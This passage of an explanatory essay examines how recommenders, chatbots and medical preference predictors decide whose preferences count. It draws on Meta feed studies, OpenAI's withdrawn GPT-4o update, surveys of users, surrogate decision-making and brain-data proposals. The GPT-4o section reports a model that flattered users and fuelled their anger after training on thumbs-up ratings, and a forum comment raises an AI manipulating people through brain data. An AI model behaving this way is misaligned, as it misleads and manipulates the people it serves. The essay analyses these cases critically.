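| Videos predicted to match that did match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Matching videos that it identified | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test counted as matches. A program that always predicted "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The old rule still had some value, because only 39% of videos picked at random would have matched.

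Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Because survey ratings and engagement both improved, the test doesn't show which Meta would favour if they conflicted.

Another Meta team looked for a survey question that would predict whether people came back. For *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues collected nearly 200,000 answers in 18 countries. Some people said whether a video matched their interests, others whether it was worth their time, and others how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Only the last question significantly improved predictions of who would return the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%. In a 14-day trial, a feed that used predicted answers to this question reduced "not interested" responses by about 2.6% but raised sessions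 per user by only 0.03%.

The question about returning measures what users expect to do, which may differ from what they want to do. Someone who is trying to watch fewer videos late at night could honestly answer "very likely", and the feed would then show her more of the videos that keep her awake. The question about interests avoids this problem, but it did not help the company predict who would return.

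Both methods estimate most of a viewer's answers from other people's. If Ruth has never answered the survey, the model can only apply patterns in other viewers' answers to her viewing record. Meta acknowledges that it still needs to improve results for people with little history and reduce bias in who receives and answers the survey.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

Explicit ratings can also mislead a company. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

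OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press to rate replies. To see how an extra signal can change the result, suppose that the existing signals give a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. These figures are invented. If w is the weight on the thumbs signal, training favours flattery when

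0.8 + 0.9w > 1.0 + 0.5w,

which is true whenever w is above 0.5. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend many hours talking to each new model, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were mainly about its tone and style, and they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

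The A/B test was also less independent of the model's training than it looked, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings along with side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do well on such a test whether or not it serves people better.

The thumbs signal represented the average preference of the few users who pressed the buttons. Frequent users probably had more influence, because they had more chances to press them, unless OpenAI corrected for this. The company then gave about 500 million weekly users the same default personality, so a person who wanted blunt criticism received the flattery that other people had rewarded.

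These ratings were stated preferences, so OpenAI could not have avoided the problem just by learning from what people said instead of what they did. A thumbs-up records only what someone thinks of one reply just after reading it. Training on similar ratings also made the models in *PRISM-X* more sycophantic.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI says such feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. These views are compatible, because a developer could investigate replies that people disliked without training the model to seek their approval.

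OpenAI said it would treat sycophancy and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and let some users volunteer to try models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let people choose among several personalities. Such a choice would make an individual's stated preference count for more than the average user's rating.

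### Finding the cause in a live system

A laboratory study might not have revealed the problem with GPT-4o. The update did well in a trial with a small number of users, and OpenAI recognised its mistake only after two days of general use. Twitter's timeline would also be hard to recreate in a laboratory, because it depended on each person's history and on what millions of other people were posting that week.

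The cause is hard to isolate because OpenAI had changed how it used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. To find out how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed, the company would have to retrain the model without it and compare the two versions.

The same people judged both timelines in the Twitter audit, so differences between people cannot explain the results. But the algorithm could show tweets from accounts that a person did not follow, which the chronological timeline left out. Some of the extra anger may have come from those accounts rather than from ranking by engagement itself. The audit also recorded people's immediate reactions, which may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political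 camps over periods of up to three months.

Even a randomised experiment can miss part of a feed's effect. If angry posts reach more people, users may learn to write more of them, which changes what everyone sees. Giving a few thousand people a different feed does not remove that incentive.

In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of the platform to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, possibly because people keep following accounts that the algorithm introduced to them. If so, the Twitter audit may have underestimated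 the algorithm's influence, because the chronological timelines it used already reflected some of that influence.

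## Surveys of users, and predictions for patients who cannot speak

X, Meta and OpenAI chose for themselves which of their users' reactions to learn from. Researchers have asked people which sources they would accept. The answers bear more directly on the question of authority than accuracy tests do, although someone who approves of a method in a survey has not necessarily consented to a product that uses it.

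### What people want an AI system to learn from

The 530 participants in *PRISM-X* compared the four chatbots, then judged six ways in which an AI system could learn what they want. In two of them, the person gives explicit input, either as instructions in plain language or as ratings of the system's answers. In the other four, the system infers what the person wants from age, gender and similar details; from all past conversations; from mood, personality or mental health; or from facial expressions and eye movements captured by a camera.

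For each method, participants used a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree) to rate how far they agreed that it would make the AI more useful to them, that it would let them keep control and preserve their autonomy, and that they would feel comfortable with it. People who gave a method a high score on one statement usually did so on the others, so Kirk and colleagues combined the three scores into a measure of acceptability. Acceptability averaged 74.2 for the two methods with explicit input and 52.5 for the four that infer. The table gives the averages for each method, calculated from the survey's regression estimates.

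| What the system would learn from | Useful | Keeps me in control | Comfortable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 77 | 74 | 77 | 76 |
| Ratings of its answers | 74 | 70 | 75 | 73 |
| Full chat history | 71 | 58 | 62 | 64 |
| Demographic details | 64 | 58 | 60 | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 56 | 47 | 47 | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements | 41 | 34 | 32 | 36 |

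Participants thought their chat history would be almost as useful as their ratings, but scored it 11 points lower for control. Many people apparently accept that a source is informative but still dislike the idea of a system using it. Participants did not object to personalisation itself. When they described how an AI system should behave, 50% mentioned personalised guidance in 2025, up from 42% in 2023.

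The camera came last on all three statements, so people both disliked it and doubted that it would help. The survey did not ask about brain recordings, so we don't know whether people would object to a recording headband less than to a camera, or much more.

The participants were also unusual. They had just spent most of an hour rating chatbots, and had come back for a second study of this kind, so they probably mind giving ratings less than most people do. About 60% had a university degree, 42% were born in Britain or the United States, and fewer than 3% were born in Asia. Approving of ratings also takes no effort, and few chatbot users give them.

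### When nobody can ask the patient

The methods that people liked best only work if the person can answer questions. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide for themselves when key medical decisions arise. Some have written an advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments they would want or who should decide for them, but only about one in three American adults has completed one, and many are too vague to help.

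*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Doctors resuscitate her, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no advance directive, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

Usually a close relative acts as the patient's *surrogate* and decides for her. In many countries the surrogate should follow the standard of *substituted judgement*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided and a normative claim that others ought to act on that decision. These correspond closely to the prediction question and the authority question. Substituted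 judgement joins the two, because the best forecast of the patient's decision becomes the reason for acting on it, whereas a streaming service can keep them separate by asking Ruth.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, suggested that clinicians could help predict what a patient would want by entering the patient's characteristics and circumstances into a database and learning what similar patients prefer. A family unsure about a breathing tube might find it useful to know, for example, that 90% of similar patients would want one.

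In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal called the *patient preference predictor*. They would survey many people about hypothetical medical situations and record their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then relate these characteristics to the choices people made, and estimate the probability that a particular patient would accept a treatment.

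Funer and Hempeler explain that Rid and Wendler considered three roles for the estimate. It could inform a discussion between doctors and family. It could be a weak default, which doctors follow unless the surrogate objects. Or it could be a strong default, which doctors set aside only if there are compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values. The predictor's authority would be very different in each role, even if its accuracy were the same.

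### How often families and predictors are right

The usual figure for surrogates' accuracy comes from a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues of studies that asked patients and surrogates about the same hypothetical situations. Surrogates were wrong about the patient's choice about 32% of the time, often because they assumed that the patient shared their preferences, according to *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025). Surrogates may still be more accurate than doctors. Discussing the subject beforehand does not seem to improve surrogates' accuracy much.

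Meier and colleagues studied 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland, whose partners had answered the same questionnaire. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. On average, they answered 1.9 of three questions about medical treatment correctly, or 63%.

Giving the most common answer to every question would have been more accurate than the partners' predictions. About 63% of the participants wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart or breathing stopped. Almost 95% wanted no life-prolonging measures if they were unlikely to regain capacity, and 59% would accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms. Someone who knew nothing about the individual would therefore score about 2.2 out of 3, or 72%, by giving these majority answers. The comparison is slightly unfair to the partners, who could answer "don't know" and got no credit for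 it.

This is a strong argument for taking group preferences seriously, but predicting the majority's answer for every patient has the same weakness as shrinkage, in an extreme form. The prediction is wrong for all of the 37% who did not want resuscitation. Husbands may be less accurate on average, but a particular husband may still know that his wife is one of the 37%.

A real predictor can do more than repeat the majority's answer. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues trained three models on data from 1,811 participants in the Swiss part of the same European survey. The first used demographic details, the second used the kind of data that medical records contain, and the third used richer information about people's preferences. All three predicted participants' wishes about resuscitation better than the participants' partners did, and the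 best accuracy was 70.6%.

That is close to the 68% in the review of surrogates, but the review covered different questions and different people, so a program that always predicts "yes" is a more useful comparison. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found that 65.2% of 1,469 people from the Swiss survey wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar in Starke's data, the best model was about five percentage points more accurate than the simple program and avoided roughly one in six of its errors. A predictor can be very accurate with no personal information when nearly everyone agrees, as they do about treatment without hope of recovery, but the available information has so far added little where people are divided and families most need help.

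All these figures measure agreement with what people said about an imagined situation. Researchers cannot check a prediction with a patient who has lost capacity. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that even if she recovers, her illness may have changed her mind. They recommend testing people shortly before they are likely to lose capacity, which would at least bring the imagined situation closer to the real one.

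The stated preferences may also rest on false beliefs. Fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds in Switzerland survive resuscitation outside a hospital. When the survey asked people to estimate this chance by choosing one of four ranges, only 9.3% chose the lowest, 0 to 25%. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation. This is only a correlation, but in earlier experiments most people declined resuscitation once they had learned the odds. A predictor trained on the survey would forecast what poorly informed people say, and would be judged accurate if its predictions matched their answers.

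Group differences can have troubling causes too. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of cultural differences. A model that used ethnicity to predict patients' wishes would count both causes as a preference for more treatment.

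### Whether patients and families want a predictor

Patients seem to like the idea of a preference predictor. Funer and Hempeler cite a 2016 survey by Wendler and colleagues as evidence that many would accept one, and *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes patients' support in earlier research as strong. Of the 26 people interviewed for that paper, all of whom had acted as surrogates, 21 supported the idea. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen.

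Most of the support was conditional. The surrogates thought that they, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. They also feared that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions might be biased against minorities. These views would be hard to reconcile with a strong default. The sample is too small to show how common they are, but it shows that patients and families may want different things from the same tool.

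Neither group has any experience of predictors. Eighteen years after predictors were first proposed, no hospital or clinic had adopted one, according to *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025).

### Naked statistical evidence

In 2018 the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raised an objection that would apply even to a very accurate group-based predictor. He compared such predictors to a legal puzzle about *naked statistical evidence*, which means statistics about a group with no specific link to the person on trial.

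Suppose 1,000 people attended a concert and only 200 of them bought tickets. The organiser picks one audience member and sues him for the ticket price. The chance that he didn't pay is 80%, and civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Yet most people think he should not lose on this evidence, because it would count equally against each of the 200 who paid. They would accept evidence from a witness who is right 80% of the time, because her testimony depends on what this man did.

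A finding that 80% of similar patients refuse a treatment resembles the ticket count. The figure would be the same even if this patient belonged to the other 20%. The opinion of the patient's daughter may be no more accurate, but it would probably have been different if her mother had wanted something different. Sharadin concluded only that anyone who considers naked statistics a serious problem in court should worry about them in hospital too.

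Other critics argue that the decision should rest on reasons the patient would have endorsed, a criticism that Funer and Hempeler describe as recurring. A woman might refuse a ventilator because of her faith, or because she watched her father die on one. A model might correctly predict her refusal from her age and education, which she would not recognise as reasons.

In 2022, Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler replied to the arguments that a predictor fails to respect a patient's freedom to choose or relies on evidence she would not have endorsed. They concluded that none of these arguments is a reason to reject the predictor.

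The comparison with a court is also weaker than it looks. A judge can dismiss a claim for lack of evidence, but doctors have no neutral option, because withholding treatment is also a decision. A wrong verdict harms one party and benefits the other, whereas wrongly treating a patient and wrongly withholding treatment both harm her. If nothing else is known about her wishes, ignoring the statistics only makes a mistake more likely. Surrogates, too, often rely on generalisations, including the assumption that other people share their preferences.

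This defence is much weaker when there is evidence about the individual. Funer and Hempeler note that patients may also care how others work out their wishes. A patient could say in advance that she dislikes statistical forecasts, or authorise the use of one if she trusts it more than her relatives' judgement.

### Learning from one patient's own words

In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a *personalised patient preference predictor* in response to the complaint about group data. Developers would further train a language model on the patient's medical records and her own writing, such as emails, blog posts and social media posts. While she was well, she could also answer questions about hypothetical treatments and say how much weight each kind of source should have. After she lost capacity, her doctors and family could use the model to predict what she would want.

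The closest tests so far have used simulated patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 of them from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each simulated patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted about 70% of the other 20 correctly. With only five choices, it was right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and with ten, 64%.

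A second study of this kind, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), simulated 605 kidney patients who chose between donor kidneys. The kidneys differed in how long they would work well, how long they would work poorly, and how long the patient would have to wait. GPT-4 predicted the patients' choices correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. One choice reveals little about a person, so much of this accuracy probably came from preferences that most patients share, such as wanting a kidney that lasts longer. Testing GPT-4 with no earlier choices would show how much these shared preferences contributed.

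A statistical model generated these patients, who had written no emails or letters. The experiments therefore show that a language model can extend a pattern of choices, as Ellis and Huang also found with lotteries, but not that it can infer a person's wishes about a ventilator from her letters. Earp and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that they have not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype, though some of them are working on one.

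Few people write much about intensive care, and a model with little relevant text from the patient has to rely on what it learned from other people's writing. A statistician who uses shrinkage can see how much weight the group received, but a language model might express the majority's view in the patient's favourite phrases, and her family could easily mistake it for her own. Critics also warn that people adapt what they post online to their audience.

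*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that doctors and family don't need the model if the patient left good evidence of her wishes, and that the model cannot help if she left none. Some cases fall in between. A patient may have left a handful of relevant remarks among thousands of messages, more than a distressed family could search in an afternoon. But a program could solve that problem by finding the remarks and showing them to the family, without making its own judgment about what she would want.

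### A patient who once said yes

Suppose Helen, who is 74, is unconscious with severe pneumonia. A group-based predictor finds that 80% of similar patients would refuse a ventilator. Helen told her daughter two years ago that she would want one.

For the prediction question, the 80% no longer describes Helen. The relevant group is now similar patients who once said what she said, and the predictor may have no data on them. Bayes' rule gives a rough substitute. Let r be the probability that a remark like hers matches what a person would decide now, and suppose that it is the same whichever way she would decide. Then

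P(she wants it, given the remark) = 0.2r / (0.2r + 0.8(1 − r)).

| Reliability of the remark (r) | Chance that she would want the ventilator |
|---|---|
| 60% | 27% |
| 70% | 37% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 95% | 83% |

The remark reverses the forecast only if it is more than 80% reliable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. So 70% is a reasonable starting estimate of a single remark's reliability, though the review did not measure this exact quantity. The estimate should be higher for a wish that Helen repeated over several years, or formed after a doctor had explained what a ventilator involves.

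The authority question depends on what kind of statement the patient made. Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order of priority. The treatment wishes she expressed come first, ideally in a directive or a planning conversation with her doctors. Next come inferences from her values, past choices and remarks on related subjects. Her best interests decide the matter only if neither is available. A predictor of either kind belongs to the middle level.

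If Helen put her wish in a directive, she made a decision, and the choices of similar patients are no reason to reverse it. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who regard a directive as an act and not merely as evidence of what someone would choose. Doctors might still have reasons specific to Helen to doubt her directive, for instance if she wrote it believing that most patients in her condition recover.

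If she made the remark in passing while watching a hospital drama, it is closer to evidence, and the calculation is relevant. Even so, a 37% chance that she would want the ventilator doesn't mean doctors should withhold it. If they wrongly withhold it, she may die against her wishes, whereas if they wrongly start it, she undergoes treatment she would have refused, but they can stop it when they learn more. With these odds, starting is the better choice if wrongly withholding the ventilator is more than about 1.7 times as bad as wrongly starting it. The predictor provides no information about that ratio, but her daughter may know something about how Helen would have judged it.

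According to Earp and colleagues, some commentators have suggested using the predictor earlier, to draft an advance directive that a person could approve or correct while she still has capacity. Helen would have seen the prediction that she would refuse a ventilator and could have crossed it out. But people might sign the draft without much thought, and the group's preference would then have the authority of their own decision.

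## Ethical arguments about whose preference should count

Helen's doctors and her daughter might agree that there is a 37% chance she would want the ventilator, but disagree about whether that figure should decide anything. Philosophers and economists have proposed four main answers to the question of which preferences should have authority. A system could act on what the person says, what her brain and body reveal, what her group prefers, or what she would want if she were better informed and had thought more carefully.

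### The person's own word

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known case for letting people decide how to live. Mill argues that even a very ordinary person understands her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He also defends individuality, arguing that choosing exercises a person's judgement and self-control, while somebody who lets the world choose her plan of life needs no ability except imitation.

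Evidence could defeat the argument from knowledge. If a headband predicted Ruth's enjoyment of films better than she could, she would no longer be the best authority on what she would enjoy. The argument from individuality would still hold, because it doesn't depend on her choosing well. *First-person authority*, the presumption that people's sincere statements about their own minds are true, is therefore different from the right to decide. A patient may badly misjudge how she would feel after losing a leg, but whether to amputate is still her decision.

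People also give instructions based on false beliefs. Mill argued that a passer-by may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. This doesn't infringe the man's liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. A streaming service nearly always has time to give a warning. If a viewer picks a documentary because she thinks a favourite director made it, the service can tell her who did. An AI shopping agent can hold an order for an hour, so it has less excuse than the passer-by for acting before it warns the user.

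Warning a person doesn't help when she knows the facts but misreports her opinion. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of what other people would think. It is a serious objection to relying on what people say, particularly about politics, religion and sex. A defender of relying on what people say can reply that they falsify their preferences for an audience, so the remedy is to ask them in private. A study in Saudi Arabia shows how much difference asking in private can make.

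### When a group misjudges its own opinion

In 2017 fewer than 15% of Saudi women had jobs, and by custom a husband usually had the final word on whether his wife worked. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew about half of the others in his group. In an anonymous questionnaire, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then offered the men a reward for guessing how many others in the room had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

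Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for cases where most people hold an opinion, wrongly believe that most others reject it, and act on that belief. Bursztyn and colleagues cite the United States in 1968, when most white people greatly overestimated other white people's support for racial segregation.

The men might have given the researchers the answer they thought foreigners or academics wanted to hear. To check, the researchers used a *list experiment* in a national survey of about 1,500 men. Some respondents saw a list of policy positions and reported only how many they supported. Others saw the same list with the statement about women's work added. If the first group supported 2.1 positions on average and the second 2.9 (invented figures), then 80% of the second group must have supported the added statement, though nobody could tell which individuals did. The list experiment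 put support for women's right to work at 80%, compared with 82% when men were asked directly. In that survey, 92% of the men underestimated other men's support.

The false belief affected what men did. At the end of the Riyadh sessions, each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Half of the men had just learned how many people in their session supported women working outside the home. Of the men who had not, 23% chose the app. The share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had, and all of the increase came from men who had underestimated that support. Three to five months later, the informed men were also more likely to report that their wives had applied for a job outside the home (about 16%, compared with 6%) or interviewed for one (about 6%, compared with 1%). The study was too small to show whether more wives had found work.

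A recommender or chatbot trained on what Saudi men did in public would probably have misjudged what they thought of wives working outside the home, since only 4% of the men in the national survey had a wife who did. If the system had then told each man that people like him disapproved, it would have strengthened the misunderstanding it had learned.

Apparent agreement of this kind can also collapse quickly, which Kuran used to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. Suppose ten colleagues all dislike a new office rule, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. The numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person whose number is 0 complains, and nobody joins in. But if one of the two people waiting for two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, she speaks up, then the next person does, and soon all ten have complained. Visible opposition has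 risen from 10% to 100%, although nobody has changed their mind about the rule.

The Saudi result is limited because agreeing that women should be *allowed* to work commits a man to very little. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* put the same questions to students at a university in Riyadh and again found that they underestimated support, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about how mothers' work affects the family. The 87% and 82% figures also describe only husbands' opinions. In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by telephone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Only 18% chose the malls, but the share was 15 points higher among women who first read that 82% of young married men supported women's work. Women who chose to work from home may therefore have done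 so more because they misjudged men's opinions than because they liked working at home.

None of this required a brain scan. Anonymity and a well-designed question were enough to uncover opinions that people had concealed from their neighbours.

### Does the brain reveal a true self?

Some people would go further and trust the implicit response over the stated one, because people shape their words to suit an audience but have much less control over what their brains do in the first half-second. Davis and colleagues hoped to detect preferences that people are unaware of or deliberately misreport. They cite a type of lie-detector test that uses EEG to look for signs that a suspect recognises details of a crime that only a guilty person would know.

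Whether someone recognises a murder weapon is a fact about their memory, though, and they cannot change it by disapproving of it. Wanting is more complicated. In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished *first-order desires*, which are desires to do things, from *second-order desires*, which are desires about what to desire. He used the term *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

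Frankfurt's main example was a drug addict who struggles in vain against her craving. She wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that her second-order volition favors abstaining. When the craving wins, she can sensibly say that it moved her against her will. Frankfurt contrasted her with an addict who has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires wins. Recordings of the two addicts' brain responses to the drug might look identical. A system that supplied the drug to both because both brains responded strongly would be acting against the first addict's will.

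Frankfurt accepted that people can want things without knowing it, so on his view a headband could reveal a desire, but that wouldn't settle what the person stands for.

A second-order desire is still only a desire, which is a difficulty for Frankfurt. Gary Watson asked why it should have special authority, since the person might disown it in turn. The problem is especially serious when the higher desire comes from social pressure. For example, a church may teach a man who is attracted to other men to wish that he were not. If the reflective desire always wins, the wish he learned from his church is treated as his real preference instead of his attraction. T. M. Scanlon describes another possibility, that a desire may belong to a person because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires, whether or not she freely adopted it. On that view, the man's attraction could be his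 own even while he rejects it. But a momentary brain response reveals little about the role of a desire in someone's life.

*The True Self*, by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, reviews psychology experiments on which desires people regard as someone's real ones. The answers depended on the values of the person judging. Liberals tended to think that the conflicted man's attraction belonged to his true self, while conservatives tended to think it did not. When a neglectful father in a story became a loving one, people said that his true self had emerged, but they attributed the opposite change to something more superficial. People sometimes assigned feelings to the true self and sometimes beliefs, depending on which they thought good. The pattern held in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity.

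Strohminger and colleagues doubt that any fact could make such judgements correct. The Psychologist quotes their remark that belief in permanently hidden authentic parts of the self "borders on the superstitious". One could accept their experimental results and still think that some desires are more central to a person than others. But the results are a reason to be wary of calling an EEG reading Ruth's true preference. An engineer who thinks thrillers are harmless fun will tend to see the real Ruth in the headband's reading, rather than in the two-star rating that an engineer who thinks thrillers are trash would favour.

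### From brain activity to welfare

A more modest argument, which doesn't depend on the idea of a true self, is only that brain data could show what makes people better off. The economist Douglas Bernheim has explained why this is so hard, though he is otherwise fairly hopeful about combining economics with neuroscience.

Researchers would need to find every kind of brain activity that reflects well-being and filter out unrelated activity in the same regions. They would then have to combine signals from different regions into one figure and add up the figures from different moments. Nothing in the brain specifies how to do either calculation. If one film gives Ruth two pleasant hours and another gives her a miserable evening that she is glad of for years, someone must decide how to weigh the evening against the years.

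Bernheim's deeper objection also applies to Ruth's classifier. A measure that researchers build from people's choices and reports gives weak grounds for overruling those choices and reports. Combining the measures does not solve this problem. Suppose Ruth gives two films the same rating but her brain responds more to the second. She may have enjoyed the second more but marked it harshly because she had seen several good films that week, or she may have enjoyed them equally and found the second more surprising. Bernheim showed that, without further assumptions, any account of her well-being can be made to fit both kinds of data. If a person chose one option however and whenever Bernheim offered it, and a neural measure favoured the other, he would assume that the measure had missed something.

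Zhu (2025), in *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?*, builds on this work by separating three things that are easy to confuse: the recording, the model of decision-making that researchers use to interpret it, and the judgement that a person is better off. A good example is *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward she expected. In the standard model it is

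error = reward now + γ × (value expected from the next situation) − (value expected from this one),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning, behave much like this formula. They fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once the animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, they fire at the cue and hardly respond to the reward itself.

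If Ruth rewatches her favourite film expecting 9 units of pleasure and gets exactly 9, her prediction error is zero, ignoring future rewards. If she then watches a film she doesn't know, expecting 2 units and getting 5, the error is +3. A service that used this error to measure enjoyment would recommend films like the second, although she enjoyed the first nearly twice as much.

Bernheim sees a use for neuroscience when a person's choices conflict. He and Antonio Rangel analysed the case of a recovering alcoholic who drinks whenever he is with other drinkers, but who at other times would gladly commit himself to not drinking. His choices alone do not show which of them to respect. However, addictive drugs appear to directly trigger the brain's signal for a better-than-expected reward, so the signal never fades as it should and the brain keeps predicting too much pleasure from a drink. This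 faulty prediction is a reason to discount the choices he makes among drinkers. The brain evidence helps to identify which of his choices was misinformed, but his own sober choice still determines the outcome.

Zhu states three conditions for such an argument. Researchers must have good evidence that the brain signal measures what it represents in their model. The model must separate mistakes from real interests. Someone must also state and defend a standard of welfare. The case for respecting the alcoholic's sober choice comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but the case based on Ruth's headband doesn't, since nobody has shown that her two stars were a mistake.

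### The case for giving AI systems brain data

Writers on forums about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, have made a different case for brain data. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* starts from the fact that AI systems learn mostly from text and images, which capture only a tiny fraction of people's intentions, thoughts and values. The workshop's participants considered using brain recordings to capture more. One proposal was to search a very large collection of recordings for common patterns that represent human values and use them to steer AI models.

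Supporters also hope for richer feedback. A person who presses thumbs-up gives one bit of information. Her brain signals might show that she found the answer funny, slightly embarrassing and not very useful, which few people would have the patience to report after every reply. *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*, a podcast with Thorsten Zander, whose company develops such devices, promises that brain signals would help AI understand what people "truly value". *Neuroscience and Alignment* argues for using neuroscience to give AI systems human values directly, partly on the grounds that the main alternatives, such as building systems that accept correction, also face serious difficulties.

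Critics on the same forums doubt that missing information about values is the main problem. A reply in *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* argues that the hard part is getting an AI system to pursue any chosen aim reliably, and that letting a system with the wrong aims read people's brains would be dangerous because it could use what it learned to manipulate them. One comment on *neurotechnology is critical for ai alignment* welcomes the use of neuroscience but says that the work will require theories of how people decide as well as more data. Another points out that developers could study a model's behaviour to train it not to deceive people, without first finding out how deception works in the human brain.

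The proposals are mostly sketches, and the brain-signal experiments described earlier do not yet support the larger hopes. Even if the proposals succeeded, they would mainly help with prediction. A system that could tell from Ruth's brain signals that a reply embarrassed her would still have to work out whether she wanted fewer replies like it, since people sometimes want to hear embarrassing things about themselves.

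If the recording mostly picks up the part of liking that people share, a system that follows it may impose the group's taste on Ruth and describe it as hers.

### What other people can claim

A group's preference can matter as evidence about what Ruth would like, as when people with similar tastes loved a film she has not seen. It can also matter because the people in the group are affected by the decision and may have claims of their own.

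A group's preferences are often very good evidence of what an individual prefers, but their accuracy doesn't give the group a right to decide. Nathaniel Sharadin's worry about naked statistics applies to Ruth as well as to patients.

A person's preference, however sincere, is not enough to settle what an AI system should do when other people are affected. Suppose Ruth shares a flat and one television with four other people. Three of them like thrillers, while Ruth and one other person like documentaries. If Ruth asked the flat's AI assistant to play documentaries every Friday, acting on her request alone would be unfair to the other four, who live there too. Other people are also affected when a chatbot gives instructions for making weapons or a feed rewards people for harassing strangers. Mill limited individual liberty at the point where it harms others.

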